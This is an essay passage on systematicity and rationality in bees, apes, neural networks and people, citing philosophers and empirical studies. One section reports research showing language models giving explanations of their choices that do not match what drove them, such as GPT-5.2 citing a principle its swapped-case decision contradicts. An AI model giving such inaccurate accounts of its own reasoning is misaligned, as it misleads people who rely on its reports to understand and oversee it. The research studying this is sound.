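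The argument from systematicity needs no such idealisation:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no coincidence, so a theory of the mind should explain it.
3. If a thought is a structure made of symbols for John, loving and the girl, and mental processes respond to that structure, the explanation is easy. The second thought uses the same symbols and the same way of combining them.
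4. If representations have no such parts, a mind might have either thought without the other, and it would be an accident that human minds have both.
5. The mind therefore uses structured representations.
6. A connectionist network could be how the brain builds a system of structured symbols, but then connectionism is a theory of the hardware and no rival to the language of thought.

*Systematicity redux* presents the last two steps as a dilemma for connectionists. If they can't explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate. If they explain it by building a language of thought out of units and connections, they have not offered an alternative.

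Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replies that Fodor and Pylyshyn examined the wrong networks. In their main example, each concept has its own unit. The network switches on the same three units for "John loves the girl" as for "the girl loves John", so nothing in the representation distinguishes the two thoughts. But most connectionists use *distributed* representations, in which each concept is a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern can change with the concept's role. In a network that Jeffrey Elman built, "Mary hit John" and "John hit Mary" produced quite different patterns. Chalmers adds that if Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument were sound as stated, it would rule out every network, including networks that imitate a conventional computer, which they agreed could represent such thoughts.

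Chalmers's reply refutes the claim that networks of this kind cannot represent structure. It is weaker against the fourth premise, since he grants that shifting patterns only make such representation possible and that early networks did not use them in the right way. Whether a network is systematic depends on its design and training. Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that this leaves human systematicity unexplained. A connectionist can answer that people also undergo long training, in a world where boys love girls and girls love boys, and that some of their systematicity may come from it. Either way, systematic behaviour alone is not enough to infer that a creature has a language of thought.

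### The bee's dance

A honeybee that has found food returns to the hive and dances on the vertical comb. The angle between the dance's axis and vertical equals the angle between the directions of the food and the sun from the hive. The number of waggles indicates the distance to the food. A bee can therefore report a great many locations, most of which no bee in that hive has reported before.

Bennett denies that the dance resembles language in the way that matters, because its meanings lie on a continuous scale. As the angle of the dance widens, so does the angle it signals, and a dance midway between two others has a meaning midway between theirs. He compares this to the difference between "Ouch!" and a louder "Ouch!", rather than the difference between "That hurts a little" and "That hurts a lot". In the second pair, separate words express how much it hurts, and the same words can be used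 in sentences about other things. The alarm calls of vervet monkeys have neither a scale nor parts, since each call is a whole message about a kind of predator.

Bennett slightly overstates the contrast between bees and people. A dance conveys direction and distance, which vary independently. If bees distinguished only 36 directions and 20 distances, they would have 720 messages. A bee that could report food far to the north and near to the south could also report food near to the north, which is a modest kind of systematicity. But bees can't use the same signs for another purpose or put one message inside another, so a bee can't report that there is no food to the north, or that another bee thinks there is.

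The dance may show only a small part of what a bee can think. In *On Being Simple Minded*, Carruthers argues that bees have beliefs and desires with parts, and that these guide action because of how the parts fit together. His evidence comes more from learning and navigation than from dancing. *Do honeybees have concepts?* (Aguilera Dreyse, 2011) replies with the generality constraint. Carruthers thinks that a bee's mind consists of separate modules, each with its own task. Aguilera Dreyse argues that if the module for recognising flowers could represent red but the module for navigating outside the hive could not, the bee could represent a red flower and a green hive but could never combine these representations to think that the hive is red.

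Carruthers accepts that bees may fail Evans's test and proposes an easier one, in which a thinker must be able to recombine each concept with *some* others. Aguilera Dreyse finds this too weak, because a small device with a few combinations fixed in its wiring would pass. That objection seems right if passing the test is meant to be sufficient for thought, but Evans stated a necessary condition, which a device may meet without being a thinker. Aguilera Dreyse's better objection is that if one module registers that a flower is yellow and another that the hive is yellow, and nothing connects the two, we have little reason to say that the bee has one concept of yellow and uses it twice. But the modules in both examples are invented, and experiments are needed to find out whether real bees can carry what they know about colour from one task to another.

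### Apes and borrowed languages

Apes' voices are not suited to speech, so most researchers who tried to teach them language used hand signs or objects. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee named Washoe in Nevada from the 1960s as though she were a deaf child. *Descartes's Language Test and Ape Language Research* (Sankey, 2010) reports that she reliably used 132 signs of American Sign Language by the age of five. To exclude the kind of cue that Clever Hans had used, one experimenter showed her an object and a second, who could not see it, recorded her sign. These trials are good evidence that she could name things, but even a large stock of names is not productive by itself.

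David Premack's chimpanzees wrote with coloured plastic shapes on a board. The best known of them, Sarah, had a vocabulary of about 130 pieces, which Premack said she used with 75 to 80% reliability. He could ask her, in a single string, to put an apple in a pail and a banana in a dish. To obey, she had to work out which fruit went in which container, which she could not do just by recognising the five words. Bennett rates this work well above the early research with signs, and accepts that Premack's animals learned principles that let them understand and produce new sentences.

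That is productivity on a small scale. Bennett's reservation is that the chimpanzees' sentences were always about what was in front of them or what they were to do next, and never about what anyone thought. Human languages have the verb "believe", and anyone who can form a sentence with it can apply it again to that sentence. In Dickens's *Our Mutual Friend*, a wife tells her husband that she believes he believes she believes they have enough money. Readers follow this without much trouble, but Bennett doubts that a chimpanzee could express it with its plaques.

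From 1973 to 1977, Herbert Terrace and his assistants at Columbia University taught signs to Nim Chimpsky to find out whether a chimpanzee could make sentences. Nim learned 125 signs, and in one two-year period observers saw him string signs together more than 20,000 times. At first the strings seemed to have a grammar, since some kinds of sign appeared in certain positions more often than chance would explain. But Sankey reports that the average length of Nim's utterances stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs while his vocabulary grew. His longest utterance had sixteen signs, but only five different ones: "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you".

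Videotape gave stronger evidence against the theory. Only about 10% of Nim's signing was spontaneous. The rest followed a teacher's signing, and nearly 40% of those responses fully or partly copied what the teacher had just signed. About half the time, Nim started signing before the teacher had finished. Any order in his strings of signs might have come from the teachers' sentences. Terrace then looked at film of Washoe and concluded that she had imitated people just as much. His findings discredited the evidence that Nim had a grammar, though they cannot show what an ape would do if taught differently.

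Kanzi, a bonobo, learned to communicate by pressing symbols on a keyboard after watching his adoptive mother's lessons. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh spent two years trying to teach her, but his mother mastered only six symbols. When she went away, Kanzi began to use the keyboard on his own. On the first morning he pressed "apple" and "chase", picked up an apple, looked at Savage-Rumbaugh and ran off. Savage-Rumbaugh and the psychologist Patricia Greenfield later found simple rules in how he combined symbols, which they cautiously called a "protogrammar".

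His understanding of spoken English is more impressive, and it is a fairer test because a creature may understand sentences it can't produce. Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues published the main experiment in 1993 as *Language Comprehension in Ape and Child*. They gave Kanzi, then eight, and a two-year-old girl named Alia about 660 spoken requests, many of them too odd for either to have practised. In the controlled trials, the speaker was out of sight, and the people in the room wore headphones so that they couldn't give hints. Kanzi responded correctly to 72% of the requests and Alia to 66%. Some requests came in pairs that used the same words in a different order, such as a request to put one object in another and a request to do the reverse. Kanzi usually followed the word order correctly, which is evidence of systematicity.

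The linguist Robert Truswell reanalysed the same data in 2017 and found that Kanzi got only about a fifth of requests right when they joined two objects with "and", such as the lighter and the shoe. Kanzi often dealt with just one of the objects. Alia got about two thirds of these requests right. Truswell's explanation is that Kanzi used word order without grouping words into phrases. If so, Kanzi could recombine words within a few patterns but could not treat a combination as part of something bigger, which recursion requires. Kanzi may instead have forgotten one of the objects, although he did manage other requests that mentioned two.

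All these animals learned systems that people had made. In *Extensive compositionality in wild bonobos* (2025), Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend studied calls that no human had taught. They recorded 700 vocalisations by 30 adult bonobos in the Kokolopori reserve in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and noted over 300 features of the circumstances, such as what the caller was doing and what happened afterwards. They used these features to map the types of call, placing those that occur in similar circumstances close together. They then checked whether the position of a two-call combination was related in a regular way to the positions of its parts.

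Four combinations passed. In one, each call added its own meaning, as in "blond dancer", which describes someone who is blond and dances. In the other three, one call seemed to modify the other, as in "bad dancer", who need not be a bad person. Earlier research had credited animals with very few combinations, almost all of them additive. The evidence is observational, so it shows that bonobos use these combinations in a patterned way, but experiments with recorded calls would be needed to find out whether listeners work out the meaning from the parts. Even if they do, a bonobo could learn four extra meanings one at a time, so Davidson's argument would not apply.

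### Neural networks

Thirty years after Fodor and Pylyshyn posed their challenge, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned it into an experiment. Their paper *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018) introduced SCAN, a set of nearly 21,000 simple commands, each paired with the actions it calls for. "Jump twice", for example, is paired with two jumps. They trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, and the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. That score is weak evidence of mastery, because most of the new commands closely resembled ones the network had been trained on.

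So the researchers changed the training to teach "jump" only on its own, alongside the full range of commands for walking, running and looking. A child who knows what "walk twice" means and learns "jump" can jump twice. The best network got 1.2% of the new jumping commands right. When the command taught only on its own was "turn left", the figure was 90%, probably because other commands, such as "walk left", had given the networks plenty of practice at turning left. After training on sequences of up to 22 actions, the best network also got only about one in five right when the sequence needed between 24 and 48.

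Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in 2023 with *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They invented nonsense words, some of which stood for coloured dots and others for operations such as repeating a dot three times. People who had seen fourteen examples interpreted new combinations correctly about 81% of the time. Lake and Baroni then trained a standard type of network on a long series of such puzzles. The words changed meaning from one puzzle to the next, so the network had to work out the meanings from the examples and recombine them to do well. It did about as well as people and made some of the same mistakes, such as treating every word as the name of a single dot. A network trained this way was wrong less than 1% of the time on the jumping commands that the earlier networks had failed on, but it was wrong every time on SCAN's longer sequences.

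The network had thus become systematic without becoming productive. The result also weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, since no one had built symbols into the network. They could still say that it had learned to implement a symbol system, and researchers would have to examine its internal workings to find out. The training is also a reason for caution, because Lake and Baroni rewarded very little besides recombination, and people learn to recombine words without such a curriculum.

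Language models are harder to test in this way because nobody can be sure what is new to them. If a model responds correctly to "jump twice", the phrase may have appeared thousands of times in its training data. One way round this is to test models on facts that texts usually state in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often failed to name her son. When the researchers trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B", the models did no better than chance at going from B to A.

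These failures concern what a model can recall, so they are not the plain failures of systematicity they first seem to be. Systematicity concerns the thoughts a creature *can* have, and models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave models the same new information either in the prompt or through further training of the weights. The models generally drew reversals and simple inferences more flexibly from the prompt. A person may also be slow to name a song when given its second line. The model's gap is much wider, but it lies in how training stores facts and does not show that the model cannot represent the reversed fact.

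Two other studies from 2025 are more like Lake and Baroni's. *Compositional-ARC*, by Philipp Mondorf and colleagues, uses shapes on a grid that move or turn according to rules. The solver sees examples of the single rules and of some combinations, then has to apply a new combination. A network with only 5.7 million weights, trained the way Lake and Baroni trained theirs, clearly outperformed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, general models many times its size. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on puzzles about scrambled letters, so that they knew exactly what the models had seen. The models wrote out correct steps for familiar combinations of operations, but their reasoning failed on new ones.

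Both results support the view that recombination depends on similar training examples, but neither is strong evidence about the best current systems. Much more capable models have since replaced the general models in the first study, and the second used networks far too small to hold a conversation. Machines are also not alone in depending on examples, since Kanzi and Alia both grew up surrounded by English. To compare machines with children fairly, we would need to know how much experience of similar cases a child needs before she can recombine a new word freely, though she seems to need hardly any for "jump".

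Models also have something like the pencil and paper that Fodor and Pylyshyn appealed to. They argued that a network cannot support productive thought because adding memory means adding units, which changes the machine. But a language model can write intermediate steps and read them back while its weights stay the same. It can process only a limited amount of text at once, though a person's supply of paper is also limited.

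### Whether a grammar is enough

A program of a dozen lines can produce an unlimited number of sentences in the toy language by picking two names and a verb at random and putting "Carol believes that" in front any number of times. It is also systematic, since it can print "Bob loves Ann" as easily as "Ann loves Bob". But nobody thinks it understands either sentence or knows who the names refer to.

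The program has only a grammar, whereas productivity by definition also requires a creature to *grasp* the sentences it forms. An examiner therefore needs an independent way to tell whether the creature grasps them, which productivity cannot supply. Adding rules for meaning is limited help. Ludwig's three rules fit easily into another short program, which would report that "la mère de la mère de Jean" refers to John's mother's mother, and would interpret a phrase that repeated "la mère de" a thousand times just as correctly. It would give the right answer to infinitely many questions about meaning without having any information about John or about what mothers are. Unlimited output is therefore poor evidence of understanding even when every item is correct.

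Recombination is better evidence of understanding when the parts have uses outside language. Kanzi responded to a request by picking up one object and putting it in another, not by producing more words, and he did something different when the words changed places. The combinations were new and the people near him could not hear them, so he was probably not following a memorised routine or a Clever Hans cue. He gives us more reason to speak of understanding than the short program does, even though the program passes a test of form that he might well fail.

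A creature can understand something without unlimited productivity. Suppose an injury left a woman unable to follow any sentence with more than one "believes that". She could understand only finitely many sentences, but she would understand "Ann loves Bob" as well as before. If she could no longer tell it from "Bob loves Ann", however, we would doubt that she understood either. Some ability to recombine does seem to be part of understanding a sentence, and Evans's constraint is plausible to that extent. But the constraint applies to each thought separately, so someone may understand who loves whom without understanding prime numbers, and a bee that cannot think of a red hive may still understand where the clover is.

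## Rationality as having reasons

Clover is good for bees, so there is a reason for a bee to fly to it. But the bee may not *have* that reason, in the sense of taking the clover to count in favour of the flight. In *Rationality* (1964), Jonathan Bennett tries to work out what a creature must be able to do before we can credit it with reasons. The book grew out of a puzzle that had stumped him, as he says in *Preface of second edition of Rationality* (1986). An amoeba moves away from a drop of acid to its south, and he could not explain why this movement doesn't count as a report of where the acid is, or at least as evidence that the amoeba has a belief about it.

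Bennett used "rationality" for whatever intellectual capacity sets humans sharply apart from all other known species. In this sense, a foolish person is as rational as a wise one. To find out what the capacity is, he started with the dancing of honeybees, which is plainly not rational, and imagined adding to it one piece at a time. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett retraces the argument in *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality* and praises the method. Starting from something simple makes it easier to see what each addition contributes, and nobody is tempted to settle the matter by looking into their own mind.

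### From honeybees to reasoners

A real bee's dance varies regularly with the direction and distance of the food. Bennett says that a rule *covers* the dances, but the bees do not have the rule. An astronomer can likewise state a rule that covers a planet's path. Conventions involve intentions and reasons, as when people drive on the left because they expect others to. So although the dance looks more like language than shivering does, because it seems to be a convention, calling it one already assumes that bees have reasons.

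Bennett's first requirement is that a creature that has a rule must be able to break it. A planet cannot break the astronomer's rule, because if it strays from the predicted path, the mistake is in the prediction. For a bee's odd dance to break a rule, something in the life of the hive has to make it count as an error. Irregularity alone is not enough, because a sick bee might dance oddly, and we could simply say that the rule covers only healthy bees.

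Bennett gives his imagined bees a new performance, denial. A bee performs it if and only if it has just observed a dance, or a flight that followed a dance, which it knows to break the rules. Suppose a bee follows a dance to a field, finds nothing there, returns and buzzes at the dancer in a special way. Before this, the rule was only part of the observer's description of the bees. To explain the buzz, the observer must say that the bee is responding to a breach of the rule. Still, although the bees can now object to a claim, they can't offer anything in support of one. A device could also compare a dance with a field and buzz at any mismatch, and we wouldn't think that it had reasons.

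**Statements about the past.** The next dances are about the past and the future, and about danger as well as food. Each tense and each topic has its own feature in the dance, so a bee that knows the rules can combine them to report that there was food at one place or that there will be danger at another. A bee can no longer check every dance by flying out to look. If one bee reports that there was nectar by the stream yesterday and another denies it, finding nectar there today does not settle the dispute, so they need some way to use other facts as evidence.

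If bees had a dance for the general statement that clover keeps its nectar all day, a bee could argue from the fact that there was nectar in the clover this morning to the conclusion that there is nectar in it now. General statements in turn depend on statements about the past, because past cases are the evidence for them. Bennett argued that a creature must have both general beliefs and beliefs about the past to have either.

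**Challenges to bad reasons.** If bees could only deny one another's claims, a single bee could destroy the hive's whole stock of reasons by denying everything, so others must be able to contest a denial. Bennett also requires a special denial, which a bee performs when and only when it knows that another has given a bad reason. A critic might agree that there is nectar in the clover but object that nectar last June is no reason to think so. The critic must see that an argument of this form is never good. Seeing that one such argument led to a false conclusion is not enough.

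Once a bee can make dated and universal statements, we can ask whether its behaviour is appropriate to something past or to something true in general. Without such statements, its behaviour could be appropriate only to what is present and particular. Bennett concluded that the ability to go beyond the present and particular is what separates us from other animals.

### The Describer

Bennett imagined the Describer to show that language alone does not provide this escape. The Describer talks quickly and efficiently about whatever is in front of him but cannot say anything about the past or anything general. Bennett invites the reader to agree that the Describer belongs on the animals' side of the line, however productive his language is, because he is more like an intricate thermometer or Geiger counter than like one of us. With language, he only "hits back at his environment". Bennett later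 saw the Describer as a forerunner of the chimpanzees who learned to use signs and plaques.

An animal can respond to its past without thinking about it. A dog may hide from a man because he looks like someone who kicked it yesterday. The kick explains why the dog now thinks this man is dangerous, but the dog need not think that anyone kicked it. It may also hide from everyone who resembles a past attacker without thinking that all such people are dangerous. Bennett went on to argue that only a creature with language can have thoughts about the past or general thoughts. He retracted that argument in 1976, but ten years later he said he had been too hasty in retracting it.

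The comparison with a thermometer is persuasive about what the Describer says, because nothing he says is ever evidence for anything else he says. It is less persuasive about the Describer himself. If he says "bull" and runs for the gate, he seems to be running *because* there is a bull, whereas a thermometer doesn't want to get away from anything. Bennett describes what the Describer reports but not what he wants, so the description can hardly show that he has no reasons for what he does.

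### Reasons that nobody has

Dennett agrees with Bennett that bees are not reasoners, but thinks Bennett missed a category between a mere cause and a reason that somebody has. Shivering has a physiological cause, but it also has a purpose, keeping the body warm, which the shivering animal may not know about. Dennett calls such reasons *free-floating rationales*. Natural selection has favoured the behaviour because of its benefit, and no creature needs to have the reason in mind.

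His best example is the gazelle that leaps high into the air while a predator chases it, which biologists call stotting. Gazelles that stot seldom get caught, even though the leaping seems to waste effort. According to the theory of costly signalling, only a strong, fast gazelle can leap like this and still escape, so a predator does well to chase a different one. An easy signal, such as a flick of the tail, would not work, because weak gazelles could give it too and predators would gain nothing by heeding it. The explanation depends on what it would be rational for a lion to conclude, but neither the lion nor the gazelle has to understand it.

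The bee's dance fits this pattern. Its purpose is communication, even if no bee has ever intended to communicate. Dennett adds that Bennett's standard would exclude young children, who perform thousands of speech acts before they show clear evidence of having reasons for what they say. If having reasons develops gradually in each child, there must be stages at which the child has more than a reflex but less than Bennett's full set of abilities.

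Free-floating rationales do not fill that gap, since trees and bacteria have them too. Hurley offers a better candidate in *Making sense of animals*, where she argues that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", having their own reasons for acting but only in a particular context. She keeps the usual requirements that the reasons form a connected whole and that the animal can make mistakes, but drops the requirement that it be able to use what it knows in any inference. An ape might then have a reason to share food with a rival but be unable to apply the same reasoning to a puzzle with counters.

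### The intentional stance

Dennett's account of belief starts from prediction. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, explains it with Dennett's favourite example, a chess-playing computer. We could try to predict its next move from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics, which Dennett calls the *physical stance*. This would work in principle but be hopeless in practice. If we know the program, we can take the *design stance* and work out what the program will do, provided nothing breaks. Or we can take the *intentional stance*, where we work out a good move from the position on the board and expect the computer to make it.

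To take the intentional stance, we credit a system with the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses and history, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs. We then predict that it will act rationally on them. Anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict this way is an *intentional system*. Dennett holds that success in prediction is a practical matter and does not depend on whether the object "really" has beliefs. He imagines a woman, Mary, and two robots. One robot's internal processes closely model Mary's, while the other produces the same actions from the same inputs by a different computation. All three are equally predictable from the intentional stance, so he credits them with the same beliefs.

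A common complaint is that this standard credits too many things with beliefs and desires. One can predict a thermostat by supposing that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. Carruthers objects that we can take the intentional stance towards even the most rigidly programmed behaviour. The *Sphex* wasp is an example. She drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside, apparently to check for intruders. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back and checks again, as many times as the experimenter moves it. Until the experimenter interferes, crediting her with a wish to protect her eggs predicts her behaviour very well.

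Bennett (1983) thinks it is too early to stop explaining animal behaviour by beliefs and desires, but his reply to Dennett, *Cognitive ethology*, sets a stricter condition for doing so. In passages Dennett quotes, Bennett allows an explanation by goals only if it brings together cases that no single mechanical generalisation covers. If a narrow range of visual patterns triggers a vervet monkey's leopard alarm, we should explain the alarm by those patterns and not by an aim of avoiding leopards. The thermostat fails this condition because one fact about a strip of metal explains everything the thermostat does. The amoeba probably fails too, if a simple chemical response moves it away from the acid.

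Dennett replies that Bennett would also have to give up the explanation of stotting, which no account of proteins and cells could replace. That seems right, but the example also shows that the intentional stance settles little about *having* reasons. We can predict the gazelle's behaviour from the stance, yet by Dennett's own account the gazelle may have no idea why it leaps. Even the chess computer meets Bennett's condition. A player who asks why it moved the bishop can find a reason for the move, but that doesn't show that the computer took anything to count in favour of the move.

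### Beliefs and desires in real bees

Carruthers credits bees with structured beliefs and desires, and he holds that these must be real, distinct states inside the creature, so being predictable is not enough. Experiments by Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues suggest that rats have such states. Rats learned to get different foods by different actions, and the experimenters then made one of the foods sickening. Later, the only action the rats stopped performing was the one that had produced that food, even though it now brought them nothing. They stopped only if they had tried the food again in the meantime and discovered that they disliked it. Habit does not explain this well, because nothing unpleasant had ever followed the action itself.

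Dickinson concluded that only a creature with beliefs about what causes what can have a mind. Carruthers thinks beliefs about the locations of things are enough. Like many insects, bees keep track of their position by adding up the directions and distances they have flown. When Randolf Menzel and colleagues released bees at random points far from the hive, the bees returned quickly, although they had never foraged more than a few metres from it. Carruthers argues that a bee can use one piece of information for opposite journeys. If nectar lies 200 metres north of the hive, the bee flies 200 metres north when it is at the hive and wants nectar, and 200 metres south when it is at the nectar and wants to go home.

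Carruthers finds it wildly implausible that bees have a separate reflex for each kind of journey, because each reflex would have to repeat the same demanding calculations of distance and direction. Bees also weigh what is on offer against how far away it is. They do not dance for even a rich source of nectar if it is too far away, and bees that watch a dance ignore it if the distance is too great.

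His most striking evidence is an experiment by James Gould, who trained some bees to feed from a boat in the middle of a lake and others to feed on the shore. When Gould made the sugar solution much richer, both groups danced in the hive, but no bee flew out over the lake. The watching bees seemed to have checked the dance against a mental map and rejected the location as implausible. In 2008, however, other researchers reported that honeybees do not reject dances for implausible places. This undermines the claim that bees judge a dance against what they know, but it does not affect the argument from navigation.

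Carruthers says that his question is different from Bennett's. The bee he describes flies north because of what it believes and wants. This is more than a free-floating rationale, because the information and the goal are the bee's own. Yet nothing suggests that the bee could wonder whether the dance was a *good* reason to go, as Bennett's imagined critics could. Whether it "takes" the nectar to count in favour of the flight depends on how strictly we read "takes". Real bees may have reasons if being moved by the right belief and desire is enough, but they do not if a creature must also be able to assess its reasons.

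### Whether a model's stated reasons are its reasons

Today's language models can do in words everything that Bennett added to his bees. They deny false claims, talk about last year, generalise, and point out that a conclusion does not follow. But Bennett stipulated that his bees challenge a reason when and only when they know it to be bad. A model has learned from vast amounts of text in which people give and criticise reasons, so it could give a reason of the right form when something else had determined its answer. A real bee poses a different problem, because it may have reasons that it cannot state.

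*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) uses the usual terms for this distinction. An explanation is *plausible* if it sounds reasonable to people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. Nobody can yet trace that whole process from a network's weights, so most researchers change the input and observe how the output changes. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and judges this generous. The experimenters then add the word "secretly". If the model's judgment changes, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

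Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, approached the question by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 agents, each of whom chose between two things of one kind. An agent called Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. For each agent they drew five random numbers between −100 and +100, one for each attribute, such as ceiling height. The agent multiplied each attribute by its number, added up the results and took the option with the higher total. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices by each agent, without ever showing the models the numbers.

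The models learned the preferences well. The weights they used in new choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. In separate conversations, the experimenters asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which had not learned the preferences. The trained models were therefore not guessing from what people usually like. They also could not have inferred the weights from their own choices, because those conversations did not include the choices. Training the models on examples of accurate reports about half the agents raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75.

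A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained, and Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose low ceilings may also train it to describe low ceilings as important, with no further connection between the description and the choice. The preferences were also unusually simple, since people rarely choose a flat by adding up five numbers.

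Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations that 18 models gave of their ordinary decisions. A model judged, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained why. Five other models then each predicted what it would say about a similar patient, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

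(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about 33%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11% and 36.5%. A model's own explanations also helped predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. The advantage was small, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family, but it held even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations draw on something about the model that an outsider who sees only its answers would miss.

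Mayne and colleagues found serious failures too. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The average score was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. If it had based its first choice on that principle, it should have gone straight on again.

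A single reversal might be chance, because models often give different answers to the same input, and each model here answered each case once. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes this a general criticism of such tests, and adds that asking for an explanation can itself make a model perform worse. Mayne and colleagues checked how much randomness mattered by running two of the models many times. A perfect predictor of Qwen3-32B would have scored about 78%, but the model's own explanations scored about 36%, so chance accounts for only part of the shortfall.

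Their measure is also limited because an explanation may help others predict a model without describing what caused its answer. A woman who says she voted for a candidate because of his tax plans may have voted for his party out of habit, and we could still use her remark to predict her next vote. To find out whether a stated reason affected a decision, we have to change the thing it mentions and see whether the decision changes. *RFEval* (2026) makes the same distinction, counting reasoning as faithful only if it is consistent and if altering it also alters the model's conclusion.

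In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose among several candidates with short profiles and to say what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. He then added the missing information to that profile. Asked which film's director had died later, one model ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. The model switched to that film when Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director died in 2010, but kept its original choice when he instead added an irrelevant sentence about a season of Chilean football.

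In his main run of 387 items with three models, the result was similar overall. When only one of the two sentences made the model switch to the rejected candidate, it was the relevant sentence about three and a half times as often as the irrelevant one. But the effect did not clearly appear with three other models, or when there were six candidates. Even an irrelevant sentence had more effect in the profile the model had named than in one it had not, so mere attention to a profile seems to play a part. When a model complained that a profile lacked something specific, the profile contained it about 32% of the time. The models were small and Rastogi worked alone, so the study cannot settle how the strongest systems behave. It does show that a model's stated reason can make a difference in some cases but not in others.

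### Preferences that change with the wording

If a creature chooses for reasons, its choices should not depend on how the options are described. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between hundreds of pairs of outcomes and found that larger models had more consistent preferences. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, occurred less than 1% of the time in the largest models. But the questions all had the same form, and the models had to pick a side. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan and colleagues surveyed models' cultural values using different forms of questions and found that the answers were unstable.

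In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, rewording also changed models' reports about their own state, such as how uncertain they were, even though the state itself had stayed the same. The swapped dilemma differs slightly because replacing four men with four women changes the facts. Someone could choose differently because of that change, but the principle GPT-5.2 gave would not justify doing so.

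### How much irrationality an understander can show

People fail tests of this sort too. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Only about one person in ten gets it right, and many choose the 4, which cannot break the rule whatever is behind it. Yet when Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a problem with the same logic in 1982, asking which drinkers they would check to enforce a minimum age for beer, nearly three quarters chose correctly.

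Human preferences also change with the wording. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked participants to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When the first was described as saving 200 people for certain and the second as having a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the first. Other participants read that 400 people would certainly die under the first programme and that the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of them chose the first, although its outcome was the same in both descriptions.

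Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Four in ten picked the pair on the far right. The shoppers explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. This is *confabulation*, a sincere but false explanation of one's own actions. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the swap, and some praised features found only in the face they had rejected.

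These results are a problem for anyone who ties belief closely to rationality. Someone taking the intentional stance credits a system with the beliefs it ought to have, and Stich complains that Dennett is infatuated with an ideal of rationality. If believing something required ideal reasoning, the people who turned over the wrong card would have no beliefs about the cards, which is absurd. They understood the letters, the numbers and the instructions, but drew a bad conclusion. Dennett calls his principles rough and ready, so he can allow for mistakes, but he needs to say how many a system can make and still count as having beliefs.

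A creature can be wrong about many of its reasons and still understand, provided that some of its beliefs guide what it does. Suppose a man says he is taking an umbrella because it is raining. If he would have taken it whatever he believed about the weather, he has misreported his reason, as people often do. But if none of his beliefs ever made a difference to what he did, we would have no grounds for saying he had reasons at all. Errors can be so widespread that there is nothing left to understand, though no particular percentage marks that limit.

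By this standard, the misleading explanations in these studies do not disqualify language models, just as shoppers' mistaken explanations for choosing a pair of stockings do not disqualify the shoppers. Plunkett's models had learned preferences that guided their choices, and they could partly report those preferences. Some of Rastogi's models changed their choice when he supplied the fact requested in their output. But the comparison with people doesn't show that models meet the standard. We know that shoppers have reasons because of many other things they do. A woman who is wrong about why she picked the pair on the right usually knows why she came into the shop, and she would have gone home if she had remembered that she already had stockings.

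## Whether a creature without language can be rational

Donald Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that a creature needs language to have beliefs or desires at all. On this view a dog, which unlike a person cannot say why it does anything, has no reasons for what it does. If he was right, researchers who look for thought in animals without language cannot find it.

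### Malcolm's dog

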